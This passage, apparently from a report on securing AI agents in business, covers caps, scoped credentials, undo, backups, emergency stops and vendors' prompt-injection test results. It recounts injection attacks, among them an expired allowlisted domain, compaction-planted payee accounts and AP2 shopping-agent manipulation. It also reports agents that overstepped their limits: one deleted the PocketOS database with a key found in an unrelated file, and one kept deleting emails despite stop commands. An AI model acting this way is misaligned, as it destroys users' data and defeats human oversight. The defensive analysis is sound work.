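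Costa and colleagues decided that such a strong guarantee would be impractical for confidential data, because after reading anything secret, the agent could hardly use any tool whose effects an outsider might notice. FIDES therefore blocks direct copying of secrets but does not stop an observer from inferring information from the order of the agent's actions. This remaining leak matters little to a company worried about payments, but for one that holds medical records, even the fact that an agent contacted a particular clinic may be confidential.

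### Rules that a model writes

Progent checks tool calls deterministically, but a model writes most of the rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantee depends on those rules being correct and complete, and that people also make mistakes when writing them by hand.

Long sessions create a further problem. When a conversation grows too long for the model, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary, which is called compaction. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex. Each time, the software put the summary where the user's latest message normally goes. A program that reads the user's request from that position then treats the summary, including anything an attacker planted in it, as the user's own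 words.

In one scenario tested on Progent, the user had stated which account to pay, and an attacker's notice gave a different account as plain information. After compaction summarized the conversation, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Rules based on the summary allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one rule-writing model and 59% with another, while rules based on the user's actual words never allowed one.

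Progent normally writes its rules once per session, but the researchers had it write new ones for each request because agents completed 68% of later tasks with new rules and only 12% with the original ones. Their defense is to authenticate each message when the user sends it and give the rule-writing model only those messages. With this change, none of 40 attacked sessions ended in a harmful action.

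The remedy can't help when the user leaves the account number to a document. Fei and colleagues prove a limit for any system that judges a record by its text alone:

P(accepts a genuine record) − P(accepts a forged record) ≤ D

D is the total variation distance, which measures how much genuine and forged records differ as text. It is 0 if they look identical and 1 if nobody could confuse them. If D is 0.1 and a company's software accepts 99% of genuine changes of bank details, it will also accept at least 89% of forged ones. A better model can't beat this limit, because the text doesn't contain enough information to tell the records apart. The company has to authenticate the source, as the phone call to the supplier does.

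### False content and stale lists

None of these controls checks whether the information used in a legitimate task is true. Suppose the clerk asks for a summary of the day's supplier emails, and one email falsely says that a delivery has arrived. Every label is correct and no rule forbids a summary, but the clerk may release a payment because of the false claim. The CaMeL paper explicitly excludes such attacks from what the system is meant to stop. The company has to check the claim against a source the supplier can't write to, such as the company's own warehouse records.

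A rule that was safe when written can also become unsafe later. In September 2025, the security firm Noma Security disclosed an attack on Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for business agents. Salesforce allowed the agent to load content only from approved domains, but the registration of one of them had expired. The researchers bought that domain for about $5 and showed that text planted in a customer enquiry form could make the agent send sales records to it, which the allowlist still permitted. Each entry on an allowlist therefore needs a named owner and a review date before the domain's registration expires.

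## Limiting what receiving systems will accept from an agent

Mistakes in the controls around an agent do less harm if the receiving system also rejects bad requests. A bank interface or booking service can check a request against its own records, which a deceptive email to the agent doesn't change.

OpenAI's comparison of an agent to a customer service worker includes a limit of this kind, a cap on refunds to each customer. An agent also needs a cap on total refunds, because a lie that gets one customer a refund may work for many others.

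Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in October 2026 that companies should treat AI models as insider risks. Financial Express' *'Insider risks': Microsoft CEO demands kill switch mechanism for advanced AI models* reports his reason, which is that any capable actor with access to important systems may err or be compromised, even if it is not malicious. Nadella would therefore separate the supply of intelligence from authority over it, as Mijares Torres (2026) reports in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella calls for 'emergency brake' on advanced AI*, so that a company can buy a model from a vendor but decide for itself what the model may do. Companies already control human insiders with spending limits and second signatures, reinforced by the threat of dismissal or prison. An agent has no job or liberty to lose, so its limits have to work without deterrence.

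Limits enforced by the receiving system also have to work when nobody is attacking. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, drew attention to a news report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and it couldn't undo the removal. A booking service that enforced its own time limit and let customers change only their own entries would have refused both actions.

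### Clark and Wilson's rules for business records

Biba's model would bar the accounts-payable assistant from changing the supplier file once it had read an email. In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson published a less restrictive model based on how businesses prevent fraud and error. It lets untrusted input change trusted records, but only through programs that check the input first.

In Clark and Wilson's model, people can change important records only by running approved programs, each of which takes the records from one valid state to another. They called such a change a well-formed transaction. In double-entry bookkeeping, for example, a payment program reduces the cash balance and the debt to the supplier together, so nobody can record one change without the other. A program that receives outside data must either turn it into a valid record or reject it. The system also keeps a list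 of who may run which program on which records.

The model's other main idea is separation of duties. In Clark and Wilson's example of a purchase, different people authorise the order, record the delivery, record the invoice and authorise the payment. The payment should go ahead only if the other steps are complete, so a thief needs several people to cooperate. The people who approve the programs and permissions can't run those programs.

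A language model can take the place of a user, who can change the records only through approved programs. It can't serve as an approved program itself, because nobody can certify what it will do with every input.

Approval by two agents built on the same model is a poor substitute for approval by two people, since one email may fool both agents. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five agencies from allied countries, recommends that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. Nadella suggests checking high-impact actions with a different model or an independent mechanism. NDTV Profit's *'AI Models Must Be Governed Like Insider Threats'* (2026) notes that using different models can reduce shared blind spots but not eliminate them. For an invoice, a program that looks up the delivery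 record is a better second check, because persuasive wording doesn't affect it.

### A separate identity and credentials for one task

If the assistant logs in as a clerk, the bank can't give it a lower limit than the clerk's, its payments appear in the logs as the clerk's, and the company can't cut it off without locking the clerk out. The Australian guidance describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises a minor tool connected to the agent can alter contracts and approve payments, and the logs look legitimate because every action came from a trusted identity. The guidance recommends giving each agent its own identity and keys.

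The service also needs to identify the person the agent is acting for. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from the software security organisation OWASP, describes a tool that is meant to read one user's documents but logs in with an account that can open every user's. The Frontier Model Forum notes that common identity systems are designed for a single authenticated party and predictable software, so recording both the agent and the user may take extra work.

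The agent's credential should cover one task and expire soon afterwards. OAuth is a widely used standard for giving software access to a service with a token instead of a password. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) lists extensions that restrict a token to one service, record a delegation and attach structured details of what the token authorises. With these, a token could let the assistant pay invoice 4471, up to $480, during the next ten minutes, and someone who stole the token could not use it for anything else.

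Ordinary OAuth permissions cover a type of action, such as making payments, so a bank can't use them to distinguish a payment to a supplier from one to a thief. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) argues that finer permissions can't solve this when the correct values, such as the amount, depend on the task or on data in another system. For example, a token for paying "today's matched invoices" doesn't let the bank check each amount against the accounting records.

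*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent can't misuse a credential that nobody issued, however capable the agent becomes. That holds only if the agent can't find another credential that allows the same action. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) therefore describes a custodian, which holds the credentials, checks that the agent has permission and carries out the operation itself. The separate payment program that keeps the bank's key away from the assistant is an example of a custodian.

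The service also has to check permission at every request. In another scenario from the Australian guidance, a support system checks permissions only at startup. An attacker who later compromises one of its components can still use sensitive account functions, because the old approval remains in force.

### Operations with fewer choices

A general operation gives an attacker many choices. OWASP recommends replacing tools such as a command shell with ones that do a single job. The operations should also be typed, which means that each field accepts only one kind of value, such as an invoice number. For the accounts-payable assistant, the replacements might look like this:

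| General operation | Narrow replacement | What an attacker can no longer choose |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer money, given an account, an amount and a reference | Pay an invoice, given its number | The account, the amount and the text of the reference |
| Run any database query | Look up the supplier for an open invoice | Which records to read, and whether to alter or delete them |
| Edit any field in a supplier's record | Propose new bank details for a supplier | Whether the change takes effect |
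| Send an email | Send the standard notice for a completed payment | The recipient and the wording |

If the payment operation has no field for an account number, an instruction to pay a thief's account fails. The database should enforce the same restriction through the permissions of the assistant's identity, in case someone finds a way around the payment operation. OWASP's example is a shopping assistant that can read the products table but can't open other tables or change anything.

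### Checking the facts before acting

A narrow operation can still run at the wrong time. Amit (2026), in *From Recon to Free Flights*, describes a fictional AI travel agent that issues a ticket without receiving any money, because false information in its conversation indicates that the customer has paid. Amit recommends that the booking service itself confirm that the payment exists. Existence alone isn't enough, though, since a record of last year's $20 payment also exists. The service should issue the ticket only if its own records show that the payment:

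- went through;
- covers this fare;
- came from this customer; and
- has not already paid for another ticket.

It should mark the payment as used in the same database transaction that issues the ticket. Otherwise, two requests that arrive together could each pass the checks and get a ticket for the same payment.

An invoice needs similar checks. Before paying, the service confirms that an employee approved the order, the warehouse recorded the delivery, the amounts agree, nobody has paid the invoice already and the account is on the approved list. These facts have to come from records that the assistant can't create or edit. If the assistant marks invoices as "cleared" and the service checks only for that mark, the service is relying on the assistant's conclusion. The assistant is still needed to read invoices in many formats and investigate mismatches.

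### Caps and approved payees

Preconditions can have mistakes in them, so the service also needs caps that apply to every payment. A cap on the amount of each payment does little by itself. At $500 a payment, an attacker could still take $1.7 million in 3,400 payments, which software could send within minutes. The service therefore has to limit the number of payments and their total as well:

most per day = the smaller of (cap per payment × payments per day) and the daily total

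A payment system can limit an agent to $500 per payment, 40 payments a day and $10,000 a day in total. Whoever sold the fake $3 licence keys may have set the price low to stay under such limits.

A daily cap should cover any 24-hour period, because if the total resets at midnight, an attacker can use two days' allowance within a few minutes. The cap should also apply to the company's whole account, whichever agent makes the request. If each credential has its own cap, an agent that can start other agents may multiply its allowance.

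Caps work for data as well as money. The company handles about 48 invoices per working day, so the assistant might need that many supplier records a day. A limit of 100 a day leaves room for busy periods but stops an attacker from copying the entire file at once. OWASP cautions that rate limits don't prevent harmful actions and only reduce the damage by giving people time to notice.

Someone other than the agent has to maintain the caps and the list of approved payees, which limits where money can go. Nadella's principles bar models from granting themselves permissions or overriding their safeguards, and the Australian guidance bars agents from changing their own privileges. The service should accept changes to its limits only through an administrator login that the agent can't use.

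### What a signed payment mandate proves

Some payment services will also require proof that a user authorised a purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, provides it through mandates, which are digitally signed records of an approval. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds. A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy a particular cart of goods, and a Payment Mandate shows the wallet provider and payment processor that the agent may pay for that cart. Both contain a hash, a short value computed from the merchant's signed version of the cart, so nobody can use approval for one cart to pay for another.

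If the user is present, they approve the finished cart on a screen that no language model controls. Otherwise, they sign an open mandate in advance that sets constraints such as permitted sellers and a price range. The agent later signs the specific purchase with its own key, and ordinary software at the merchant and the wallet provider checks the purchase against the constraints.

A valid signature proves that the holder of a key approved these exact details and that nobody has altered them since, which is useful evidence in a dispute. It doesn't prove that the user wanted the product or that the agent chose it based on true information. *Whispers of Wealth* (Debi and Zhu, 2026) found that prompt injection could manipulate a shopping agent using AP2's first version. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection, treats every agent as a potential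 attacker and relies on constraints to limit the worst outcome.

Those constraints help only if a developer includes them. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) found in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* that one of AP2's two sample shopping agents omits them, and that the checking software reports no violations when the list of constraints is empty. In that sample the user confirms the finished cart, so the protection depends on the user checking it carefully.

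Louck and colleagues also tested what a dishonest merchant could achieve through product listings alone. They used the small Gemini models that AP2's sample agents use by default:

| What the agent did | Attack success rate | Proposed defence |
|---|---|---|
| Looked up another user's payment methods | 90% | The service identifies the user from the session, so the agent can't name someone else |
| Built a cart that differed from what the user saw | 56% | Software compares each line of the cart with the listing |
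| Chose a more expensive product because of a false claim about stock or product lineage | 73.3% | Software asks the user to confirm spending they didn't authorise |

The first attack happens before a cart exists, so no mandate covers it. In the tests, the defences against the first two attacks blocked them without refusing any legitimate purchases, because both attacks leave a mismatch that software can find. The third attack leaves no mismatch, since the cart agrees with the listing and every signature is valid. A stated budget limits the overspending from this attack and spares the user repeated requests for confirmation.

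Reuse of mandates is another weakness. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) lists 48 threats to AP2 v0.2, eight of them high-risk in at least one way of deploying it, and requires that any reuse of an open mandate stay within its cumulative limits. AP2 instructs the shopping agent not to approve overlapping purchases under one open mandate, but it permits payment providers to reject them rather than requiring it. An important cap therefore depends partly on the agent it is supposed to restrain. A company that uses mandates should ask its payment provider whether it keeps a running total for each one.

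### The assistant's maximum loss

Suppose the assistant starts with the company's bank login and full access to the supplier file. The account holds $1.2 million for the month's suppliers and the $500,000 reserve. If an attacker fully controls the assistant, the company could lose up to $1.7 million, plus any overdraft.

The company first limits the assistant to invoices under $500 and a total of $10,000 a day, while clerks release larger payments. On an average day the assistant pays about 24 small invoices, worth perhaps $6,000, so it rarely reaches the daily cap. But losses can still exceed $10,000 a day because the assistant can edit account numbers. An attacker could change every supplier's account and wait for the clerks to send the large payments. If nobody complains for six weeks, about $1.7 million goes to the wrong accounts, nearly all of it in payments that the cap doesn't cover.

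The company then restricts the assistant to proposing new bank details, which an employee checks by phone. The payment service also caps total payments to recently changed accounts at $10,000 a week, regardless of who releases them. An account should count as recently changed for longer than the six weeks it may take to discover a fraud, or the cap will lapse while the thief is still collecting payments.

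| Setup | Main way to lose money | Maximum loss |
|---|---|---|
| Full access to the bank and supplier file | Empty the account | $1.7 million within minutes |
| Daily cap, but the assistant can edit account numbers | Clerks pay altered accounts for six weeks | About $1.7 million |
| Daily cap, no power to change accounts, and a weekly limit on recently changed ones | An employee approves a thief's account, and a flaw lets false small invoices through | $70,000 |

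The last figure adds $60,000, from six weeks of payments to recently changed accounts, to one day's cap of $10,000. Counting only one day assumes that a clerk compares each day's payments with the delivery records, and that the service won't pay anything the next day until the clerk signs off. Each day the clerk misses a fraud could add another $10,000. The calculation covers only payments, so the company has to set separate limits on leaks and deletions.

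A $70,000 loss would hurt, but the company's reserve could cover it. The loss may still be too large under the Australian guidance, which recommends that organisations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A tight enough cap arguably makes paying small invoices low-risk, though the guidance doesn't specify a threshold.

### What the limits cost

Every cap will block some legitimate work. If a supplier that bills $40,000 a month really does change banks, the $10,000 weekly limit spreads its next payment over four weeks. A second employee could raise the limit for that supplier after another phone call, but this could add $80,000, the value of two monthly payments, to the maximum loss. The company has to choose between delaying an honest supplier's payment and relying more on its phone checks.

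Staff who run into a cap every week will probably ask someone to raise it permanently. Basing the cap on the busiest day of the past year, rather than the average day, avoids much of this. The service should also send refused requests to a person, with the reason for the refusal, since some agents look for another route when a control blocks them. The Frontier Model Forum notes that credentials that expire after each task fit poorly with recurring work, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day, which is one of the main reasons people use agents.

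A patient attacker can stay below every cap. Caps on totals still limit the loss, but a theft of $400 a day attracts less attention than one of $10,000 and may last much longer. Besides capping each supplier's monthly total, the company can look for unusual patterns across many small payments. An attacker could also use up the daily allowance with junk payments and delay genuine ones. A company paying invoices can usually accept such delays in exchange for limiting theft, but they could be dangerous for a hospital ordering medicine.

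Many older services let any valid login do everything. The company can put its own small program between the agent and such a service to hold the login and enforce the limits. A flaw in that program could expose the whole account, but the program is much easier to test than a model and never has to interpret an email. For an old database, the company can give the agent a read-only copy with the confidential columns removed.

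If the bank's portal has no adjustable limits, the company can open a second account with no overdraft, move $10,000 into it each morning and give the assistant access only to that account. An attacker with full control of the login can then spend no more than the account's balance.

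## Delaying, reversing and recovering from an agent's actions

A cap limits how much a wrong action can cost, but somebody still has to notice the mistake, stop the agent and repair the damage. The right repair depends on what kind of action it was. The five classes that Waghmare and Sufi propose reduce to three kinds here, leaving out actions that change nothing:

| Kind of action | Accounts-payable example | Protection beforehand | Remedy afterwards |
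|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly reversible | Blanking a supplier's phone number | Save the old value or stage the change | Restore the old value |
| Compensable | Paying an honest supplier twice | Hold the payment | Get a refund or deduct it from the next invoice |
| Irreversible | Sending one supplier's prices to another | Hold the message until someone has checked it | Warn the people affected |

### Undoing a change exactly

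A staged change is an edit that the system records but doesn't apply until someone has reviewed it. In a dry run, the service shows what an operation would do without doing it. Both can go out of date if the records change after the review, so the service should apply only the exact change it displayed, and reject it if anything relevant has changed since.

Soft deletion and version history help undo an action the agent has already taken. Soft deletion hides a record immediately but erases it only after a set period, and version history keeps every earlier value.

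Restoring an old copy can destroy later work, as Waghmare and Sufi's file experiment showed. They also tested two safer methods. The first restores the file only if nobody has edited it since the agent did, and otherwise leaves the decision to a person. The second compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version. It removed the agent's edit and kept the later one when the edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the decision to a person when they were on the same line.

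Suppose the assistant blanks 400 suppliers' phone numbers on Monday, and staff retype 30 of them by Wednesday. Restoring the whole file from before the assistant's change would overwrite those 30 and every other edit since. The software should instead restore only the phone numbers that are still blank.

Standard undo commands can also reverse the wrong action. In another of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, the agent saved a change in Git, a common version control system, and then a colleague saved another. The usual command for undoing the latest change removed the colleague's change from the branch and left the agent's in place.

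### How PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds

In April 2026, with no attacker involved, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking management software for car rental firms. Crane gives the founder's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a test environment when a credential didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched for a key, found one in an unrelated file and deleted the volume with a single command. The volume held both the live data and its backups.

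The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane helped the firms rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Soft deletion would have limited the loss most directly. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but the programming interface that the agent used erased them immediately. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so a 48-hour window would have been ample. Railway has since extended that window to the programming interface and to backups.

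A key with narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion. Crane had created the key to manage web domains and says that Railway offered no way to restrict it. Abdelwahab says that narrower keys existed, but concedes that the process for creating them steered people towards the broadest one.

Railway also keeps off-site copies for disasters, and it recovered the data within days, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). PocketOS was lucky that Railway had copies that neither PocketOS nor the agent could reach.

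### Backups the agent can't reach

Version history isn't a backup if the agent can delete it. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a coding agent that was clearing out a test folder in September 2026. It followed links from that folder to the developer's live files and deleted 48,218 files in under two minutes. It also destroyed Git's stored copies, so thousands of files couldn't be recovered even though Git could still list their names.

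A separate backup program should copy the data, using its own login, to storage that blocks deletions until a set date. If the agent sends the copies itself, it needs a credential for the backup store, and an attacker who controls the agent can use that credential too. The company also has to keep backups for longer than a mistake might go unnoticed. If an agent slowly corrupts supplier records and nobody notices for six weeks, a company that keeps only 30 days of backups will find the damage in all of them.

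Railway's guide, *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, warns that "a backup you have never restored is unverified". TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* reports that after an agent deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club, a learning community, Amazon's cloud service restored the data within 24 hours. The owner then added daily restore tests, backups in more places and protection against deletion, but changed nothing about the agent.

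### GoEx

When an agent's actions can be reliably undone, people can check its work after it acts. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued in *GoEX* that this is often easier than judging a proposed command, because people can see the result. They concede that some work, such as an audit report, requires checking the process instead. Their system, GoEx, combines undo with damage confinement, which limits what the agent can reach when no undo exists.

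For databases, GoEx offers two kinds of undo:

- **Versioning** leaves the database transaction open until the user accepts the result or cancels it. The database guarantees the undo, but other users may have to wait.
- **Reversal** makes the change at once and relies on an opposite operation that a language model writes. GoEx first tries the pair on a small imitation of the database, which the model also writes. Other users can keep working, but nothing guarantees that the reversal is right.

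GoEx keeps a table of web service operations and their known reversals. If an operation is new, the model proposes a reversal and GoEx records whether it worked, so the model can be wrong "at most once". Even one failed reversal is unacceptable for a large payment. Developers can avoid this risk by filling in the table themselves and restricting the agent to the operations in it.

GoEx, Patil and colleagues' system, used a crude method to confine damage. It searched the user's request for the name of a service, such as Slack, and released only that service's credentials. Their example of an undo, deleting a sent Slack message, is also limited, because it doesn't help if someone has already read the message.

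### Sagas

Some tasks take too long to hold a database transaction open, or involve several organisations' systems. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed dividing such a task into steps, each with a compensating step that cancels its effect. They called the sequence a saga. If the first k steps succeed and the next one fails, software runs the compensations in reverse order:

T₁, T₂, …, Tₖ, Cₖ, …, C₂, C₁

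Here T is a step and C is its compensation. For example, to settle a disputed bill, the accounts-payable assistant might cancel the original invoice, apply a credit note and pay the corrected amount. If the bank rejects the payment, the software removes the credit note and then reopens the invoice.

Compensation doesn't erase what happened. Other people can see a cancelled invoice and act on it before the software reopens it. A compensation can also fail, so the software must be able to repeat it safely. It therefore makes sense to put the step that is hardest to reverse last.

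Compensation also tends to depend on the other party's honesty. A genuine supplier will usually return a duplicate payment, but if the money went to a thief, the company has to ask banks to freeze it. Security Point Break (2026) reports that an FBI team tried to freeze $1.16 billion across 3,900 cases in 2025 and succeeded with 58% of it. A company can't assume it will recover 58% of a loss, because the FBI's process only accepts cases that meet certain criteria, and money that left six weeks ago has probably been moved again.

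Two recent systems, SagaLLM and STRATUS, apply sagas to agents. According to Kang and colleagues, SagaLLM prepares compensating steps when it builds a workflow, while STRATUS uses an undo agent to reverse a recorded stack of actions. They object that people can audit either system's rollback only after it has run. An attacker who controls the agent might also influence any compensating steps the agent writes, so developers should write those steps in advance for consequential actions.

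### Holding what nobody can take back

Disclosing data is the main irreversible action. UT Austin's lecture slides give the example of an agent that uploads a secret key to a stranger's server. Restoring the agent's files doesn't delete the stranger's copy. The company can cancel the key so that it no longer works, but it has no similar remedy for a leaked price list or patient's diagnosis. It has to protect data before the data leaves, by limiting where the agent can send it or by delaying the transfer long enough to check it.

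*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that delays an agent's outgoing actions until the end of a task. Suppose an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and writes to the team on Slack. Each step is normal, but the message may contain the key. Cordon makes file changes in a separate copy, holds the message in an outbox and records that the summary came from the logs. It then checks the whole task and either releases both the file changes and the message or discards them.

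In tests, Cordon stopped all 45 risky workflows before any harmful effect took hold, while adaptations of existing defences stopped 14. By the rule of three, its true miss rate on similar workflows could still be as high as about 7%. An outbox also can't hold a message, such as a question to a supplier, if the agent needs the reply to continue. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) lets some reversible actions go ahead and compensates for them if the task fails, but holds irreversible ones. Holding protects only against actions that somebody has correctly classified as irreversible.

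Payment services already use delays in a similar way:

- AssoConnect, a platform for nonprofits, waits five days before paying out to a new bank account and emails all the main administrators.
- Inland Revenue, New Zealand's tax office, may hold refunds briefly after someone adds a bank account, so that the taxpayer can object.
- Suncorp Bank's *What is Payment on Hold?* says the bank may hold riskier payments, such as some to new payees, and usually resolves them within 24 hours.
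- UK banks may delay a payment they reasonably suspect is fraudulent until the end of the fourth business day after receiving the order, as EMM Legal explains.

A hold prevents a loss only if someone discovers the problem before the hold ends. A five-day hold doesn't help if the supplier complains after six weeks, unless the hold prompts somebody to check. The accounting system should therefore notify the supplier of a changed account, using the contact details on file before the change. This gives the company a second chance to catch the fraud if an employee has approved the change without phoning the supplier.

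### Detection time and loss

The maximum for any loss that builds up gradually is also the loss rate multiplied by the time to detection, up to any cap on the total.

If a company caps an agent's payments at €5,000 a day and takes three days to detect a fraud, it can lose €15,000. A 24-hour hold, with an employee reviewing the held payments every day, reduces this by the share the employee catches:

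loss = €15,000 × (1 − share caught)

If the employee catches 60% of the false payments by value, the company loses €6,000. If the employee catches only 13.6%, the rate for the paid testers in Anthropic's study, the company loses about €13,000. Even without review, the hold would save the last day's €5,000, because that money would not yet have left when the company discovered the fraud.

The accounts-payable company's estimated loss through recently changed accounts is $60,000. It could reduce this by phoning each supplier a week after the first payment to a new account and asking whether the money arrived. If that call always exposed the fraud, the loss would fall to about $10,000.

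The agent at PocketOS deleted everything at once, so faster detection would not have saved the database. To guard against sudden losses like this, a company needs a delay before an agent's action takes effect, a cap on how much the agent can do at once, or a separate copy of the data.

### Logs and an emergency stop

To detect and repair problems, the company needs a log that the agent can't alter. The program between the agent and each service should write the log, using storage that accepts new entries but doesn't allow edits. Each entry should include the agent's identity, the user it acted for, the request, the old and new values, and the result. If the program writes one entry before the action and another after it, a crash in between leaves the first entry without the second, so the company can see which action to investigate. TechInformed reports that the Australian-led guidance recommends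 monitoring all of an agent's operations, including its use of memory, and logging changes to identities and privileges.

Telling an agent to stop is unreliable. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit's coding agent deleted a live company database during a declared freeze on changes. In February 2026, an AI safety researcher at Meta connected an assistant called OpenClaw to her Gmail account, and it went on deleting and archiving hundreds of emails despite her commands to stop, according to Channel 24's *Claude Code удалил 48 000 файлов пользователя без его согласия*. A typed command is more text for the model to interpret, so an emergency stop has to work outside the model:

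1. Block the agent's new requests at the services it uses, and revoke its credentials, including any it passed to other agents.
2. Stop the running program and its scheduled jobs.
3. Cancel held payments and unsent messages.
4. Compare the log with the services' records to find actions that finished, failed or stopped halfway.

The company should run a drill to time how long revoking the agent's access takes to stop it, because some services accept a revoked token until it expires. Stopping the agent doesn't undo actions that have already taken effect, so *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines rollback as returning to an earlier checkpoint and running compensations for those actions.

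Safeguards can block repairs, as when auto mode blocked restarts and clean-up. For actions that auto mode is designed never to approve, Anthropic tells users to leave the mode or run the command themselves. An authorised employee therefore needs a separate recovery login that still works after the company has revoked the agent's. Holds also need an exception, because a five-day wait for every changed bank account would delay restoring the supplier's real one. The system could let the employee immediately restore an account that the company had verified and paid before the incident, while still holding any other change.

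### When the restored state is wrong

Many agent tools can return a session to an earlier checkpoint, but this may restore only the agent's context. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes what the agent knows from what it has changed in the world. If the accounts-payable assistant pays an invoice and someone returns the assistant to a checkpoint from before the payment, it has no record of having paid and may pay again. Waghmare and Sufi cite a system called ACRFence that records irreversible effects to limit such retries. The payment service's own check for invoices already paid would also prevent a second payment.

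Restoring a database can cause a similar mismatch with other organisations' records. After Crane restored the three-month-old backup, PocketOS's newest customers no longer had accounts, but its payment provider, Stripe, was still billing them. Crane expected the reconciliation to take weeks. A recovery plan should therefore list every outside system that will have newer records, and name someone to reconcile each one before the agent starts work again.

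## How vendors should state the risk that remains

A company can work out how much it would lose if an attacker took over its agent, because it sets the agent's limits and can test them. To work out how likely a takeover is, it needs help from the vendor, which trained the model, built the safeguards and ran the tests. What vendors publish about this likelihood varies a lot, sometimes between two documents from the same vendor.

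### What five vendors publish

The table compares statements from five large vendors.

| Statement | Where the agent works | Attacker assumed | Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Coding, structured tools, screens, browsing | Fixed lists of attacks, and an automated attacker with 200 attempts per scenario | Both off and on in most tests | Per attempt and per scenario |
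| OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Coding, structured tools, screens | An automated attacker, and a fixed list of attacks with up to 15 attempts | On in the fixed-list test | Averages |
| OpenAI on the Atlas browser, December 2025 | Browsing | An automated attacker that could read the agent's private reasoning | A retrained model and stronger safeguards | None |
| Google on Chrome's agent, December 2025 | Browsing | Malicious web pages | On | None |
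| Microsoft on EchoLeak, June 2025 | Copilot's handling of email | An outsider who sends one email | On | None, but a severity score |
| Meta's Agents Rule of Two, October 2025 | Any agent | One whose injection succeeds | Assumed to fail | None |

Anthropic's statement is the most complete. The company even notes that its browser results include the model with every safeguard off only for comparison, and that this configuration doesn't exist in the product.

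Google has published an attack success rate of 0.7% for the Gemini 4 Argon model, but none for Chrome's agent with its critic and site lists. Microsoft's research on spotlighting and FIDES includes attack success rates for prototypes built on older models, but not for Copilot. The EchoLeak score measures how serious one flaw was, not how often future attacks will work.

A statement of risk can be useful without a number. Meta's rule gives no rate, but a company can apply it the same day by removing a permission from an agent.

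### Statements made in words

OpenAI made the best-known statement of this kind in December 2025, when it wrote that prompt injection, much like scams and social engineering, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The statement comes near the end of *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), which announces a security update. OpenAI had trained a model to find attacks on the Atlas agent, then trained the agent to resist them. In one attack, a user asks for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email leads the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

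The forecast is candid and probably right, but it would be true whether an agent fell for one attack in a million or one in three. OpenAI also expects its work to reduce real-world risk "materially", but the post gives no attack success rate from before or after the update, so customers can't tell from it how much safer Atlas became.

Press coverage focused on the forecast. In *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, Nolan (2025) wrote that the forecast raised questions about whether agents can ever operate safely on the open web. The OECD's *OpenAI Admits Ongoing Security Risks from Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic AI* (2025) classified the announcement as an "AI hazard", a circumstance that could plausibly lead to harm. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, using agents for tasks such as banking is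 hard to justify until the underlying flaw is fixed.

That last conclusion is too strong, because a bank can guarantee that an agent's account never pays out more than its balance, even if nobody can guarantee that the model will resist every injection. The Decoder makes a better point about responsibility. People can learn to spot scams, but only OpenAI can repair its model, so the comparison with scams risks passing a technical problem to users. OpenAI's post sensibly advises users to keep the agent logged out where possible, read confirmation requests carefully and give narrow instructions, but the studies of human approval found that people stop reading requests carefully.

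Vague praise is as hard to use as a vague warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the launch summary for GPT-6 Astra, describes the model as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card gives two measurements of the improvement. OpenAI reports that the model resisted 99.79% of attacks in the company's own test of indirect injection, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the failure rate fell about eighteenfold, to 0.21%. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, about threefold. Both are real improvements, but a customer would make different decisions at 0.21% and 8.5%.

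Even a perfect score can mislead. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an update from August, gives GPT-5.6 Sol 1.000 out of 1 for resisting known attacks through connectors, the links between ChatGPT and services such as email. The 27.0% for a model of the same name appeared four weeks later, and anyone relying on the 1.000 would have had no warning of it. OpenAI has since rightly dropped the connectors test from its system cards because recent models score at or near the maximum.

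### When zero becomes "solved"

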